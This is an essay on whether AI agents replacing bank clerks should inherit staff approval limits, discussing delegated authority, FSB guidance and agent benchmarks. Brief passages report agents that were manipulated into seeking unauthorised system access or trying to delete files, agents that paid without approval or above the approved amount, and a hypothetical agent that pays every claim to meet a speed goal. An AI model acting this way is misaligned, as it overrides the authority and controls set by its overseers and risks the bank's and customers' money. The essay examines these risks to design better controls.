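# Should AI agents in banks have the same approval limits as the staff they replace?

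## What an approval limit is and how bank staff get one

An approval limit, which bankers also call a signing limit, is the largest amount a person or system may approve without someone else's consent. Banks set limits on most decisions that move money or put it at risk, such as sending a payment, refunding a charge, making a loan or writing off a debt (giving up on collecting it). Staff need a colleague with a higher limit to approve anything above their own.

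Banks have begun to give parts of this work to AI agents. An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to choose and carry out steps in other systems to reach a goal. To settle a refund request, for example, an agent might read the customer's complaint, look up the transaction, check the case against the bank's refund policy and credit the account, deciding the order of those steps itself. The clerk who used to do that job had an approval limit, and the agent needs one too, or something in its place. The simplest option is to give the agent the clerk's limit, but whether that is wise depends on why the bank chose that limit for the clerk.

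An invented refund desk illustrates two kinds of limit. It has 20 clerks, who may each approve refunds of up to $500. Each clerk handles 60 refunds a day, averaging $80 per refund. The $500 is a *per-case limit*, which caps the value of one decision. A *total limit* caps the summed value of decisions over a period, for a customer or across all copies of an agent. For example, a rule that no customer could receive more than $1,000 in refunds in a year would stop a clerk from settling a $2,000 claim as four refunds of $500. This desk has only the per-case limit.

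Limits usually work alongside a second control called *maker-checker*, in which one person prepares a transaction and a different person approves it. Bankers also call this a four-eyes check, and they sometimes require a third person, making it six eyes. A limit lets one person act alone up to some amount, while maker-checker lets nobody act alone on the transactions it covers. Sumeet Chabria, a former Bank of America operations executive who founded the firm ThoughtLinks, gave high-value payments, settlement instructions and sanctions screening as examples of maker-checker in American Banker's *Digital workers are coming. Managing them is a new challenge*.

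### From the board to the branch

*Delegated authority* is power to commit the bank, which its board passes down to named roles with limits attached. *Lending and Loan Portfolio Risk Management* (July 2026) gives a good public account of how this works. It is the volume on loans in the handbook used by examiners at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States.

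The authority to approve loans starts with the board, or a credit committee of the board, which approves how much credit risk the bank will take and its overall risk limits. The board also typically approves the bank's lending policies every year. These policies name the people who may approve loans, change loan terms and grant exceptions, and they generally give each approver or committee a specific limit, either in dollars or as a percentage of the bank's capital (the owners' money, which absorbs losses). The board itself generally reviews any commercial loan big enough to hurt the bank's finances if the borrower defaults.

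Below the board, banks can arrange lending authority in several ways. One loan officer may decide alone, which is quick and makes it clear who is responsible. A committee may decide, which pools knowledge but takes longer and divides responsibility among its members. Many arrangements fall between the two, with successive levels of approval that have higher limits. The level a loan must reach depends on its size, its risk rating, the borrower's history and any exceptions to policy. The OCC does not recommend one arrangement over the others, but it tells examiners to check that whoever approved a loan had enough authority to do so. The US Federal Reserve's *Commercial Bank Exam Manual* (2020) includes a checklist that covers whether the board has adopted written policies setting the loan authority of committees and individual officers.

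Few outsiders see banks' approval limits, but some Indian banks publish theirs. *Maximum Credit sanctioning powers to various authorities*, from a lender known by the initials KGB, lists the limits at every level of authority. Indian banks count in lakh, and one lakh is 100,000 rupees.

| Who may approve | Limit (lakh rupees) | Limit (million rupees) |
|---|---|---|
| Branch head, category A | 10 | 1 |
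| Branch head, category B | 20 | 2 |
| Branch head, category C | 30 | 3 |
| Branch head, categories D and E | 60 | 6 |
| Loan cell | 100 | 10 |
| Regional office committee under a chief manager | 125 | 12.5 |
| Regional office committee under an assistant general manager | 175 | 17.5 |
| General manager's committee | 200 | 20 |
| Chairman's committee | 500 | 50 |

At KGB, a branch head can approve loans alone up to 10, 20, 30 or 60 lakh, and only committees can approve loans of 125 lakh or more. The chairman's committee can approve loans fifty times as large as the smallest branch can. The schedule excludes some lending, including loans against deposits, gold loans, education loans and guarantees fully backed by deposits. Loans backed by deposits or gold are probably excluded because the bank already holds the security, so the size of the loan is a poor guide to what the bank could lose.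 That does not explain the exclusion of education loans, which presumably have their own rules.

The schedule stops at the branch head. Staff below that level get their limits through further delegation, in which the board authorises an executive to set limits for everyone beneath. At Repco Bank, another Indian lender, a committee of the board approves credit up to 3,000 lakh rupees and the full board approves anything larger. The managing director may be given authority to set the limits of other executives and officers. Bank of Baroda's *Particular / Details about the Bank* describes lending and administrative powers for every officer from grade I to grade VIII, according to position. The board decides how much power each grade gets. These powers also cover much smaller matters than loans. The contents list of the bank's *Discretionary Administrative Powers* (2020), which its board approved,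 includes waiving service charges, much like what the refund clerks do with their $500 limit.

Authority to approve a transaction does not include authority to pay out the money. The OCC calls separation of duties a fundamental control for all banking operations, and gives the example of a loan officer who may approve a loan but may not release the money or make the accounting entries. Staff who release the money typically report to someone outside lending, so that the loan officer cannot pressure them. Small banks may have too few staff to separate these duties, and examiners then look for controls that would catch a wrong payment afterwards. The Basel Committee, which writes global standards for bank supervision, takes a similar approach. It first issued principles on operational risk (the risk of loss from failures of people, processes and systems) in 2003 and updated them in *Revisions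 to the principles for the sound management of operational risk* (2021). Under Principle 9, a sound control programme needs appropriate segregation of duties, according to *Principles for Sound Management of Operational Risk (PSMOR)*, a summary from the Bank for International Settlements, which hosts the committee.

### Granting, raising and withdrawing a limit

Under these published rules, the approval limit depends on the post. KGB sets a branch head's limit, such as 10 lakh or 60 lakh, by the category of the branch, regardless of how good that branch head is. The bank considers the individual when it decides whom to put in the post and whether to leave them there.

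The OCC, a US bank supervisor, warns that a bank may take on too much credit risk when it lets a lender approve loans alone without the ethics, knowledge or experience that authority requires. Examiners therefore assess the experience, education, training and demonstrated competence of lending staff. They also consider whether each underwriter (the employee who judges whether a loan is sound) has authority that matches their skills. Training typically covers the law, the bank's products and policies, the documents each type of loan requires, and financial analysis.

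A track record takes longer to build. Banks have staff who review loans independently of the officers who made them. Banks also track policy exceptions and overrides, including how those loans later performed. A manager considering raising a loan officer's limit can use these reviews and records as evidence. Similarly, a refund desk supervisor could re-examine a sample of each clerk's refunds before raising anyone's limit from $500 to, say, $1,000.

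A bank needs less evidence to cut an approval limit than to raise it. Bank of Baroda's list of powers includes one to revoke or restrict what the bank has delegated to lower levels of management. Managers learn of problems through reports. The OCC expects management to report breaches of board limits promptly, and the operational risk reports that the BIS describes should also cover breaches of thresholds and limits. On the OCC's rating scale, the best-run banks take "timely remedial or corrective action" when staff breach their responsibilities. The bank can lower a limit, or a manager can require a second signature for a while.

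A bank's schedule assigns an approval limit to a post, so an AI agent that takes over the post automatically gets the same limit. It does not get the appointment, training file or record of sampled decisions, which belong to the person who held the post.

### What the bank assumes about the person

These rules rest on four assumptions, and the most obvious is that staff have been trained. A bank gives authority to people who have learned the products, the law and the policy, and supervisors check that staff were trained and have kept their knowledge current.

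Staff also need judgment for cases the policy does not settle. US safety rules for banks, which the OCC reprints in its handbook, require a lender to consider the borrower's character and willingness to repay, and no formula can measure either. The OCC warns that if a policy is too detailed, exceptions become normal and hide real trends. If it is too loose, as with a rule that a business must have a "reasonable" operating history, the loan officer can decide almost anything. A policy between these extremes leaves staff some discretion, and the approval limit sets how much money an employee may commit when using it. On the refund desk, for example, a clerk might notice that three new customers have sent in the same complaint in nearly the same words. Each claim is under $500 and meets the policy, but she stops to ask someone about them.

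The bank also assumes that it can discipline the approver and that the approver knows this. The OCC lists clear accountability as an advantage of individual authority and its loss as a drawback of committees. When a bank pays loan officers only for the volume they lend, some will compromise on quality to meet their targets, so the OCC wants pay to reflect how the loans turn out. These controls depend on the approver caring about pay, reputation and keeping the job.

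Approval limits rest on an unwritten assumption that staff work at human speed. Supervisors do look at workloads, but their concern is that an officer with too many borrowers can't look after each one properly. A schedule like KGB's has no column for how much a branch head may lend in a month, and for people it hardly needs one. If the 10 lakh cap applies loan by loan, a category A branch head who approves one loan at the full limit on each of 250 working days would approve 2,500 lakh in a year, five times what the chairman's committee may approve in a single decision. The cap would permit that, but it doesn't happen because a proper loan takes time, there are too few borrowers, and such a run would attract attention.

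A refund clerk who spends eight minutes on each refund can handle 60 in an eight-hour day. At an average of $80 each, the clerk pays out 60 × $80 = $4,800 on an ordinary day. If every refund were at the $500 limit, the clerk would pay out 60 × $500 = $30,000. The $500 limit therefore also sets an unwritten ceiling of $30,000 a day per clerk, because a clerk has time for only 60 refunds. The ceiling for all twenty clerks is $600,000 a day, compared with $96,000 paid out on an ordinary day.

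Banks do set explicit limits on totals, but mostly above the level of individual staff. The OCC lists caps on aggregate loans and on concentrations of lending, typically set as a percentage of capital. These caps protect the bank's whole portfolio from becoming too concentrated, but would not limit how much a single clerk approves in total.

Most approval limits probably reflect both how large a loss the bank will tolerate from one bad decision and how much it trusts the approver, in proportions that banks do not publish. If only loss tolerance mattered, an agent could take over an employee's limit unchanged. Near the top of the ladder, limits do largely reflect loss tolerance. A board reviews the loans that could damage the bank, whoever recommends them, and a limit stated as a percentage of capital is openly based on what the bank can absorb. Loss tolerance explains less lower down, where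 a clerk still has to ask before giving a $501 refund that would hurt no bank. The OCC's warning about ethics, knowledge and experience would also be odd advice if the approver's qualities had no bearing on the right amount.

### The agents banks run, and the agents customers send

Many banks already use software to make decisions on car loans, credit cards and small business loans. In the arrangement the OCC describes, the software applies rules on credit history, income and amount, then approves the application, refuses it, or recommends approval or refusal to a member of staff, who considers the recommendation. The appropriate level of management has to approve the criteria under the bank's internal delegations, and the bank should keep a clear audit trail. The software therefore has delegated authority, as staff do, and its limit is part of the criteria.

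An AI agent reaches its answer differently from the rule-based system, in which somebody wrote each test in advance. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates financial regulators internationally. Its June 2026 consultation report, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, uses the term agentic AI for systems that can independently plan, reason and carry out complex goals made up of several tasks. The refund agent decides for itself which records to open and how to interpret a customer's story. This latitude makes it useful for work that used to need a clerk, but it also means management cannot simply approve a list of criteria.

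Leong Yung Chee, chief financial officer of the Singapore bank UOB, discussed the limits of trust in AI agents at a panel in Singapore on 19 November 2026. The Business Times' *AI agents not something to be 'let loose' on customers' life savings* reports that UOB has around 300 uses of data, analytics and AI, including 30 live internal bots that function as AI agents. They support staff in identity and money-laundering checks, fraud detection and customer service. In the same article, a vice-president of Tencent, the Chinese technology company, described a use closer to the work of a refund desk. Tencent's payments business handles customer complaints through a workflow with agentic AI, and the time to investigate one has fallen from more than 20 days to four. Complaints trebled after regulators opened new channels, and the team handled them with the same headcount. These figures come from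 Tencent, which sells its own AI agent.

The FSB found that banks across the sector were moving quickly to use AI in operations and risk management, but more cautiously where it would make core financial decisions in the front office. Chabria's 2025 account in American Banker is consistent with that. In the banks he worked with, every agent had a job scope and a human manager who supervised it directly and frequently certified that it was performing as expected. No bank let an agent work unsupervised. One was considering using agents for four-eyes checks, where software would do the checker's job. An agent that approves all of a desk's refunds alone would go further than anything UOB or Chabria described, but it is a plausible next step, and banks will have to set the agent's approval limit before they take it.

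AI agents that replace bank staff are easy to confuse with the outside companies' AI assistants that customers use, which have had far more press. In the autumn of 2026, customers began using these assistants to act on their accounts, and several large US banks blocked or restricted them. Citigroup does not let third-party agents log in to customer accounts or carry out transactions on its digital platforms, though some outside services may still read account data with the customer's permission. Bank of America is restricting agents' access to deposits until it has worked out who is liable for payments that an AI authorises, and wants a human to approve money leaving an account. JPMorgan Chase will block outside agents until its own protective tools are ready, and spoke of "rogue agents" that could number in the thousands. The Paypers (2026) reported these positions in October. By the time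 of the Singapore panel, according to The Business Times, some banks were rewriting their user agreements to make customers responsible for what their agents do.

The banks also had a commercial reason for the bans. An assistant that sweeps idle cash into accounts paying 3% or more would take away very cheap funding. The Paypers cites an estimate by the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo that paying 3% on such balances would cost JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo $47 billion a year. The bans are therefore weak evidence about how much these banks trust their own agents.

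The two kinds of agent also differ legally. A customer's agent has whatever authority the customer gave it, and disputes are about whether the customer really gave that authority and who pays if not. A bank's own agent, like a clerk, has authority delegated by the board, and the bank is responsible for the result. Leong told The Business Times that "accountability cannot be outsourced": if a customer loses money through an AI tool the bank deployed, the customer will sue the bank, not the software company. He also thought the rules for outside agents lagged behind those for a bank's internal ones. Approval limits, as used here, concern only the agents that banks run themselves.

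### One agent takes over the desk

Now the bank replaces the twenty clerks with a single AI agent, which takes over all 1,200 daily cases. The customers, the refund policy and the average refund of $80 stay the same, so on an ordinary day the agent pays out the same $96,000 that the clerks did. The authority schedule still lists a $500 limit for the job title "refund clerk". The bank has three broad ways to deal with that entry.

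*Matching* means that the agent gets the staff limit of $500 per refund and passes anything larger to a person, as a clerk would.

*Lowering* means giving the agent the same kind of limit as staff, but for a smaller amount. The agent might approve refunds up to $100 and send the rest to staff, so the bank would need to keep some of its clerks.

*Restructuring* means setting limits of a different kind. The bank could cap the total the agent pays out in a day or to any one customer. It could add a rate limit, which caps how many actions the agent may take in a given time, or approval triggers, which are conditions that require the agent to stop and ask a person whatever the amount. One such trigger could be three near-identical complaints from new customers. A bank that keeps the $500 limit and adds a daily ceiling has also restructured, because it has replaced the unwritten limit set by the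 length of the clerks' working day with a written one.

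## The argument for giving agents the same limit as staff

The case for matching starts with the refund and ignores who approves it. If the bank wrongly refunds $300, it loses $300 whether a clerk or an AI agent made the mistake. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An approval limit should reflect the risk of the action, not the kind of actor that takes it.
2. An AI agent may be at least as accurate as the clerk it replaces.
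3. A lower limit for the agent brings delay and cost without reducing risk.
4. So the agent's limit should match the clerk's.

Premise 1 has some official support. In its June 2026 draft, the FSB wrote that it and other international bodies favour "technology-neutral" approaches to AI risk, which roughly means that controls should depend on the risk, not the type of software. In July, the Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA, 2026) asked the FSB to keep that approach in the final version. GFMA is a trade body for large banks and other financial firms, which have an obvious interest in avoiding special rules.

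The same FSB draft nevertheless listed special controls for agents. It suggested human approval or dual authorisation for agents' financial transactions above a certain value, but gave no figure. A bank could follow that suggestion and still give its refund agent the clerk's $500 limit, because the clerk also needs someone else's approval for anything larger.

### The charge of a double standard

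Suppose the bank rechecks a sample of its clerks' refunds and finds that it should not have paid 1% of them. The desk makes 1,200 refunds a day, so about 12 are wrong, and if these are of average size they cost 12 × $80 = $960. The bank has accepted this loss for years. It then tests the agent on the same cases and finds an error rate of 0.5%, or six wrong refunds a day at a cost of $480.

If the bank now caps the agent at $100 and leaves the clerks at $500, it accepts the larger loss from people but not the smaller one from software. Someone who favours matching limits can fairly ask why, since an $80 mistake costs the bank's shareholders the same whether a clerk or an agent makes it. The fact that the agent is a machine doesn't explain why its mistake is worse.

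The bank has also tested the controls around the staff limit. An auditor can check a $500 limit by pulling every refund above $500 and looking up who approved it, and the same check works if the approver is an agent. A new kind of limit needs new reports and tests, and for a while nobody will know whether it works. JPMorgan Chase wrote in its *Response to Consultation*, a letter to the FSB dated 22 July 2026, that it had found it most effective to use its existing governance and risk frameworks for AI. This only partly supports giving agents the same limit as staff, because JPMorgan also wanted to adapt those frameworks to the particular risks of agents.

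The argument supports a limit at least as high as the clerk's, but not necessarily the same limit. If limits should follow risk and the agent makes half as many mistakes as the clerk, that could justify a higher limit. The practical reason to keep the agent's limit at $500 is that the bank already knows how to run a desk with that limit.

### Equal accuracy, unequal volume

Premise 1 can't mean that the approver never matters, because banks set different limits for different staff. At KGB, the Indian lender, a category B branch head may approve a loan of 15 lakh rupees that a category A branch head may not.

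A defender of matching can reply that a limit should reflect what the bank can expect to lose, and what it could lose at worst, when a given approver takes a given action. Whether the approver is a person or a program matters only if it changes those amounts. A bank gives a trainee less authority than an experienced officer because the trainee is more likely to be wrong, and it should treat software with a trainee's error rate the same way. This is a better version of premise 1, but it makes the argument depend more on premise 2, because the bank now has to know how the agent performs.

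A harder case is two approvers with the same error rate but different workloads. Suppose the clerk and the agent each wrongly pay 1% of refunds. The expected loss per refund is then 1% × $80 = $0.80 for both, so they get the same limit under premise 1. But the clerk handles 60 refunds a day and loses the bank an expected $48 a day, while the agent handles 1,200 and loses it an expected $960.

Comparing the agent with one clerk is unfair because it replaced twenty, who together also lost 20 × $48 = $960 a day. If the desk still receives 1,200 cases, the agent's workload doesn't make it a worse risk than the desk was, provided its mistakes are no more clustered than the clerks' were.

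A problem arises if the number of cases grows, even though no single refund is riskier than before. Customers might discover that refunds now arrive within a minute, and requests might rise to 6,000 a day. Twenty clerks would still decide only 1,200, and a manager would notice the queue. The agent would decide all 6,000, pay out $480,000 and get 60 refunds wrong, at a cost of $4,800.

A lower per-case limit would be a clumsy way to deal with this. To bring losses back to $960 a day, the limit would have to be low enough to cut the agent's approvals to $96,000 a day. Staff would then have to handle the other $384,000 of refunds, four times what the whole desk used to pay out in a day.

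Premise 1 therefore holds for the limit on each refund. If each refund carries the same risk, the bank has a good reason to keep the $500 limit for agents. But it has no reason to leave the number of refunds uncapped. It could do that with clerks only because their working hours limited how many they could approve. How much it needs a total limit depends on how fast agents work and how often they repeat the same mistake across many cases.

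### What the accuracy comparison has to cover

Premise 2 is that an agent *may* be as accurate as a clerk. That is reason enough not to rule out equal limits in advance, but before adopting them a bank needs to know that the agent it plans to use is as accurate as a clerk on the bank's own refunds. Test evidence is needed to show whether agents meet that standard, and a single error rate can mislead in several ways.

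The test may leave out the difficult cases. The refund policy settles most claims, and an agent could match the clerks on those while doing much worse on the few that need judgment, such as the near-identical complaints from the three new customers. The test may also include only honest customers. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) describes a case study from the FSB's final report in which a large life insurer tested its AI agents. The tests showed that people could manipulate the agents into trying to get into systems they had no permission to use, and one agent tried to delete data files. Fraudsters trick clerks too, so this doesn't show that agents are worse. But the bank has to compare how often each is tricked, and an error rate on ordinary refunds won't show that.

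The comparison can also go out of date. The FSB warned in the final report that agents' actions and capabilities can change, "especially if they gain access to new tools or receive new prompts", as quoted in PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026). Clerks change too, but twenty of them rarely change at once. If the bank rewrites the agent's instructions, the 0.5% it measured last month is for a system it no longer uses. JPMorgan Chase wants firms to evaluate the whole workflow, including the tools the agent uses and the records it retrieves, and to continue after the agent goes live. An agent with an excellent model can still pay the wrong customer if it looks up the wrong account.

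### Whether a lower limit reduces risk

Premise 3 seems to follow from premise 2. If the agent and the clerk are equally accurate, passing a $300 refund from the agent to the clerk leaves the chance of error at 1% and makes the customer wait longer.

This is correct if the clerk decides the case from scratch. But if the clerk checks the agent's decision, the bank loses money only when the agent is wrong and the clerk misses the mistake. If the clerk catches half of the agent's mistakes, the error rate on those refunds falls from 1% to 0.5%. A lower limit can then reduce risk even though the clerk is no more accurate than the agent.

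A second person could have caught half of the clerks' mistakes too, but the bank decided long ago that a second check wasn't worth paying for on refunds under $500. If the agent is as accurate as the clerks, the bank needs to explain why the check is now worth the money.

Premise 3 also depends on how many mistakes reviewers catch and what their time costs. In its draft, the FSB suggested that firms investigate cases where people consistently approve an agent's recommendations without changing them, a habit called rubber-stamping. At a desk where that happens, a $100 limit adds delays and a reviewer's salary without reducing the error rate, which is consistent with premise 3.

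The bank is applying a double standard only if accuracy is the one relevant difference between the agent and the clerks, and it may not be. The bank has checked its clerks' refunds for years and the agent's for perhaps a few weeks, so it has more reason to trust its figure for the clerks' error rate. The clerks' 12 wrong refunds a day come from twenty people with different bad habits, while the agent's may all come from one misreading of the policy. A clerk who keeps paying false claims can also lose her job. If these differences affect how much the bank could lose, the bank can cite them and still accept premise 1. But a bank that has measured the agent properly on its own refunds and can't show any such difference has no good reason to set the agent's limit below $500.

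### The dispute over "synthetic employees"

A more literal comparison treats the agent as a kind of employee, entitled to whatever limit goes with the post. The FSB briefly proposed treating agents as a kind of employee, but it didn't conclude that they should have the same limits as staff.

Section 3.7 of the FSB's June draft listed steps for overseeing generative AI and agents. In the last one, the FSB suggested that as firms used more agents, they could adapt their human resources controls and processes "in a way that treats them as synthetic employees". The sentence didn't specify which controls.

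Some banks were already doing something similar, including those Sumeet Chabria describes, which gave each agent a human manager. The FSB also had reason to expect more agents. The Standard's *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* cites a Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance survey in which 52% of financial-sector respondents reported actively using agents, although more than half of those were only running pilots.

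The rest of the draft fits the phrase poorly. The FSB warned that agents pose "a distinct challenge for human oversight", as The Standard reported. In the section on cyber security, it also recommended managing agents' access to systems differently, because methods designed for human users have limitations. Under this approach, the FSB explained, software grants, changes or withdraws permissions in real time according to the circumstances, which is not how human resources departments manage clerks.

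In its July letter, JPMorgan Chase objected to "framing AI agents as 'synthetic employees.'" It granted that some ways of tracing an agent's actions may resemble controls on employees, but it wanted firms to concentrate on what they need for "attribution, accountability, and risk-based oversight." It asked for records that distinguish an agent's actions from those of people and ordinary software. It also wanted firms to consider limiting each agent to the access and authority that its approved purpose requires, and to assign clear human accountability for it.

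In its letter, JPMorgan called agents "decision-capable actors" working under delegated authority, which is close to how a bank might describe a clerk. The larger difference is that a clerk answers for her own refunds, with a supervisor above her, whereas in JPMorgan's scheme identifiable people own the agent, its approved use, its controls and the important decisions it makes. JPMorgan acknowledged that many of these practices are new and that firms don't yet apply them uniformly, so its letter is much stronger evidence of what one very large bank considers sensible than of what works.

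The respondents listed by the FSB (2026) also include the American Bankers Association and the Association of German Banks. JPMorgan wrote that it supported many of the comments from trade associations.

The FSB's final report, published on 15 October 2026, did not include the recommendation. According to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*, a Reuters report, the FSB now tells firms to recognise that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. It also advises firms to set triggers for when an agent must seek human approval. The FSB attributed its stronger recommendations on agents to feedback on the draft, growing interest in the technology and its distinct risks.

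Reuters did not link the removal to JPMorgan or any other respondent. The reasons also differ, since JPMorgan objected that the label distracts from the controls a firm needs, while the FSB's new sentence is about how agents reach decisions. The final practices are voluntary, like the draft ones, so a bank may still manage its agents through its human resources department if it finds that useful.

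### What follows from the comparison with employees

Comparing agents with staff is most useful for identity, access rights and records. Each clerk has her own login, and the FSB recommended in its draft that firms give each agent its own identifier. If the refund agent worked through a clerk's login instead, the log would show her approving well over a thousand refunds a day, and an auditor couldn't tell which she had decided herself.

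Clerks also get access only to the systems their job requires. The FSB suggested the same for agents, under the name "least privilege", and for the sub-agents that carry out parts of their tasks. The refund agent has to read complaints and transactions and to credit accounts, but it doesn't need to change a customer's address. The FSB also suggested that firms restrict agents' direct access to payment systems, so that a person carries out the payment. This resembles the rule that a loan officer may not release the money for a loan.

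The draft suggests keeping more extensive records for agents than most banks keep for staff. These would cover the agent's reasoning at each decision, the tools and data it used, and the outcome, including what the agent counted as success. JPMorgan Chase would also record who authorised each important action and how that authority passed from one agent to another. With these records, a bank could investigate a wrong refund by an agent in more detail than one by a clerk, who may not remember the case. That would support the claim that the staff limit remains auditable when an agent uses it.

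These controls don't determine how high an agent's approval limit should be, though. The trainee and the head of the refund desk both have logins, restricted access and a record of what they approve, but they have different limits. A bank could apply the same controls to an agent and would still have to decide whether its limit should be $100, $500 or $5,000.

The comparison may even favour a lower limit at first, because a new agent most resembles a new recruit. A cautious supervisor might start a recruit at $100 and raise her limit once her refunds had proved sound for a few months. At a bank where the limit goes with the post, as at KGB, the recruit wouldn't get the post until she had shown that she could do the job. Either way, the clerk gets the $500 limit only after showing competence, and an agent treated as an employee would have to do the same.

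It is also unclear whose limit the agent should match. JPMorgan Chase distinguished agents that have an independent identity, agents that act on behalf of a particular person and agents that operate as privileged parts of the bank's systems. The first kind could have its own entry in the authority schedule. An agent acting for the head of the desk might work under her limit, which is presumably well above $500. The closest precedent for the third kind is automated lending software, which has a limit among its approved criteria. Only the first kind looks much like a clerk, and for the other two "the same limit as staff" could mean several amounts.

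The FSB's change of mind doesn't refute the argument for matching, because premise 1 is that the kind of actor doesn't matter, so the argument never relied on agents being like employees. The new warning about goals does bear on premise 2, because an agent can misread its instructions and still stay within its limit. If the bank told the refund agent to resolve complaints quickly, and the agent responded by paying every claim it could, each payment would still be $500 or less.

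## Training, judgment and the evidence that an agent is competent

A refund clerk with a $500 limit has usually shown her bank that she can settle a claim correctly (*capability*), that she settles the sixtieth claim of the day as well as the first (*reliability*), and that she stops and asks someone when several claims look oddly alike (*judgment*). A supervisor who works beside a recruit for a few months can see all three at once, so a bank has little reason to test them separately. But an AI agent often has some of these qualities without the others.

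Before a bank gives an agent the same approval limit as a clerk, it needs evidence that the agent is competent. In *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026), Hsu (who formerly ran the OCC as Acting Comptroller), Bankhwal and colleagues propose a kind of certificate for each agent. The bank would write a claim that testing could disprove, covering how independently the agent works, in what setting, which actions it may take and which controls contain it. For an agent that handles card refunds, the claim might be that it settles refunds of up to $500 without approval, asks a person when records conflict, and can't change customer details. The bank would also set minimum results in advance. If one requirement was that the agent never pays above its limit, an agent that did so in testing would fail, however good its average results were.

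This is a working draft from September 2026, so it has no track record. It responds to a gap in American supervision, where the federal banking agencies left agentic AI out of their April 2026 model risk guidance, SR 26-2, and pointed banks to their broader risk management.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Testers measure reliability by giving an agent the same task several times. A common score is *pass^k*, which counts a task only if the agent succeeds in all k attempts. *Learning on the Job* (2026), a study of agents on banking tasks, describes it as a deliberately strict measure. If an agent has a 90% chance of success on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding eight times in a row is 0.9^8, or about 43%.

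In a real test, nobody knows the agent's true pass rate, so testers estimate pass^k from repeated attempts. If the agent attempts a task n times, pass^k is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain only passes. For example, if it passes six of eight attempts, 15 of the 70 possible groups of four contain only passes, so pass^4 is 15 ÷ 70, or 21%. Testers then average this over all the tasks.

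Two agents with the same average pass rate can score very differently on this measure. Suppose both pass half of all attempts. The first always passes half of the tasks and always fails the rest, so its pass^8 is 50%. The second has an even chance on every attempt at every task, so its pass^8 is 0.5^8, or about 0.4%. A bank can use the first agent by giving it only the tasks it always gets right, but the second has no such tasks.

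Repeated attempts are realistic in fraud cases because a fraudster can file again, even though most customers file a claim once. If the agent wrongly pays a certain false claim 1% of the time, and each attempt is independent, ten attempts give the fraudster a 1 − 0.99^10 = 9.6% chance of at least one payment. Pass^10 measures the chance that the agent refuses all ten times, which is the only outcome in which the bank loses nothing.

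### How agents score on banking work

τ-bench is a family of tests in which an agent serves a simulated customer, played by another AI model, and changes records in a database. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) recommends it for studying reliability because its tasks bring out realistic failures, such as breaking a policy or misunderstanding what the customer wants. Shi, Zytek and colleagues (2026), in *τ-Knowledge*, added a banking version in March 2026. It has 97 tasks, such as disputing a charge or replacing a lost card, and the agent has to find the bank's rules in 698 documents. An average task draws on 18.6 of those documents and takes 9.5 actions. The agent passes only if the database ends up in exactly the right state.

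The best model passed 25.5% of tasks on a single attempt, and no setup passed more than 13.4% of tasks on all four attempts. When the testers gave the agent the right documents, the best score rose only to 39.7%, so finding the rules was only part of the difficulty.

Scores have risen since. Sierra's *τ-knowledge* (2026), an update from the benchmark's developer, which also sells customer-service agents, reports that GPT-5.5 scored 37.4% on a single attempt and 20.6% when it had to succeed on all four. On Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, a leaderboard run by a model-testing firm, Qwen3.8 Max led in December 2026 with 51.3%. The setups differ, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but the best single-attempt score roughly doubled in nine months.

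*Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) tested newer models on work closer to a bank's back office. The benchmark has 50 tasks in two simulated banks, and each model attempted each task eight times. In half of the tasks the agent works alone from one instruction, and in the other half it assists a simulated relationship manager, who supplies information, approves payments and changes his instructions. A full pass requires the agent to meet every requirement.

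| Model | Working alone: attempts passed | Working alone: tasks passed all eight times | With manager: attempts passed | With manager: tasks passed all eight times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 38.5% | 0 of 25 | 36.5% | 1 of 25 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 42.0% | 6 of 25 | 44.0% | 2 of 25 |
| Grok 4.7 | 34.0% | 1 of 25 | 36.5% | 0 of 25 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 55.0% | 8 of 25 | 42.5% | 5 of 25 |

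Of the 25 tasks with a manager, Grok passed 22 at least once but none every time. Sol passed only 14 at least once, but it passed five every time. Grok is closer to the second of the two invented agents above, and Sol to the first. A bank choosing between them for a narrow job might sensibly prefer Sol, even though there were more tasks that Sol never passed.

Agents working alone also left required actions undone in 173 (30%) of the 574 attempts in which they reached the right main decision. A refund agent with this fault might approve a refund and never credit the account.

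Rupawalla, the sole author, keeps the tasks private, so other researchers can't easily rerun the test. Sol graded the attempts, including its own, and Grok played the manager for every model. As a check, Opus graded the same attempts and agreed with Sol on at least 97.8% of full passes and failures. This suggests the grading is consistent, but it doesn't rule out a bias that both graders share.

Both benchmarks compare models with one another, not with bank staff. Human reviewers worked through at least one correct solution to each τ-bench banking task, which shows that a person can solve the tasks but not how often a clerk would. At NatWest, a British bank, Atreya, Wagner and colleagues (2026) built an agent that questions distressed customers and routes their cases. *Helping Customers in Distress* reports a 30.6% increase in classification accuracy on the bank's historical cases, but routing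 a case is a much smaller power than approving a payment.

A clerk who failed half her tasks wouldn't get a $500 limit. But most refund claims are simpler than these tasks, and Sierra notes that leading models routinely pass more than 80% of single attempts on τ-bench's airline, retail and telecom tests. The low banking scores are a reason to test the agent on the bank's own refunds, but they don't predict its error rate there.

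### Knowing when to stop and ask

The bank also needs to know whether the agent recognises cases that the policy doesn't settle and asks about them. JPMorgan Chase suggested to the FSB that firms define when an agent should stop, seek confirmation or defer to a person, taking into account the consequences of an action and whether the firm could reverse it. Getting the agent to follow those rules is harder than defining them.

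Rupawalla audited nine tasks in which the agent needed approval before moving money. Agents made a payment in 255 attempts and broke the approval requirement in 41 (16%). In 31 of those they paid before anyone had approved, in five they paid more than the approved amount, and in five they paid slightly less. One agent had approval for $43,650, saw that a revised request was still pending, and transferred $51,800 anyway. Grok made 67 payments without a breach, so agents can follow the rule, but a bank can't assume that a capable agent will.

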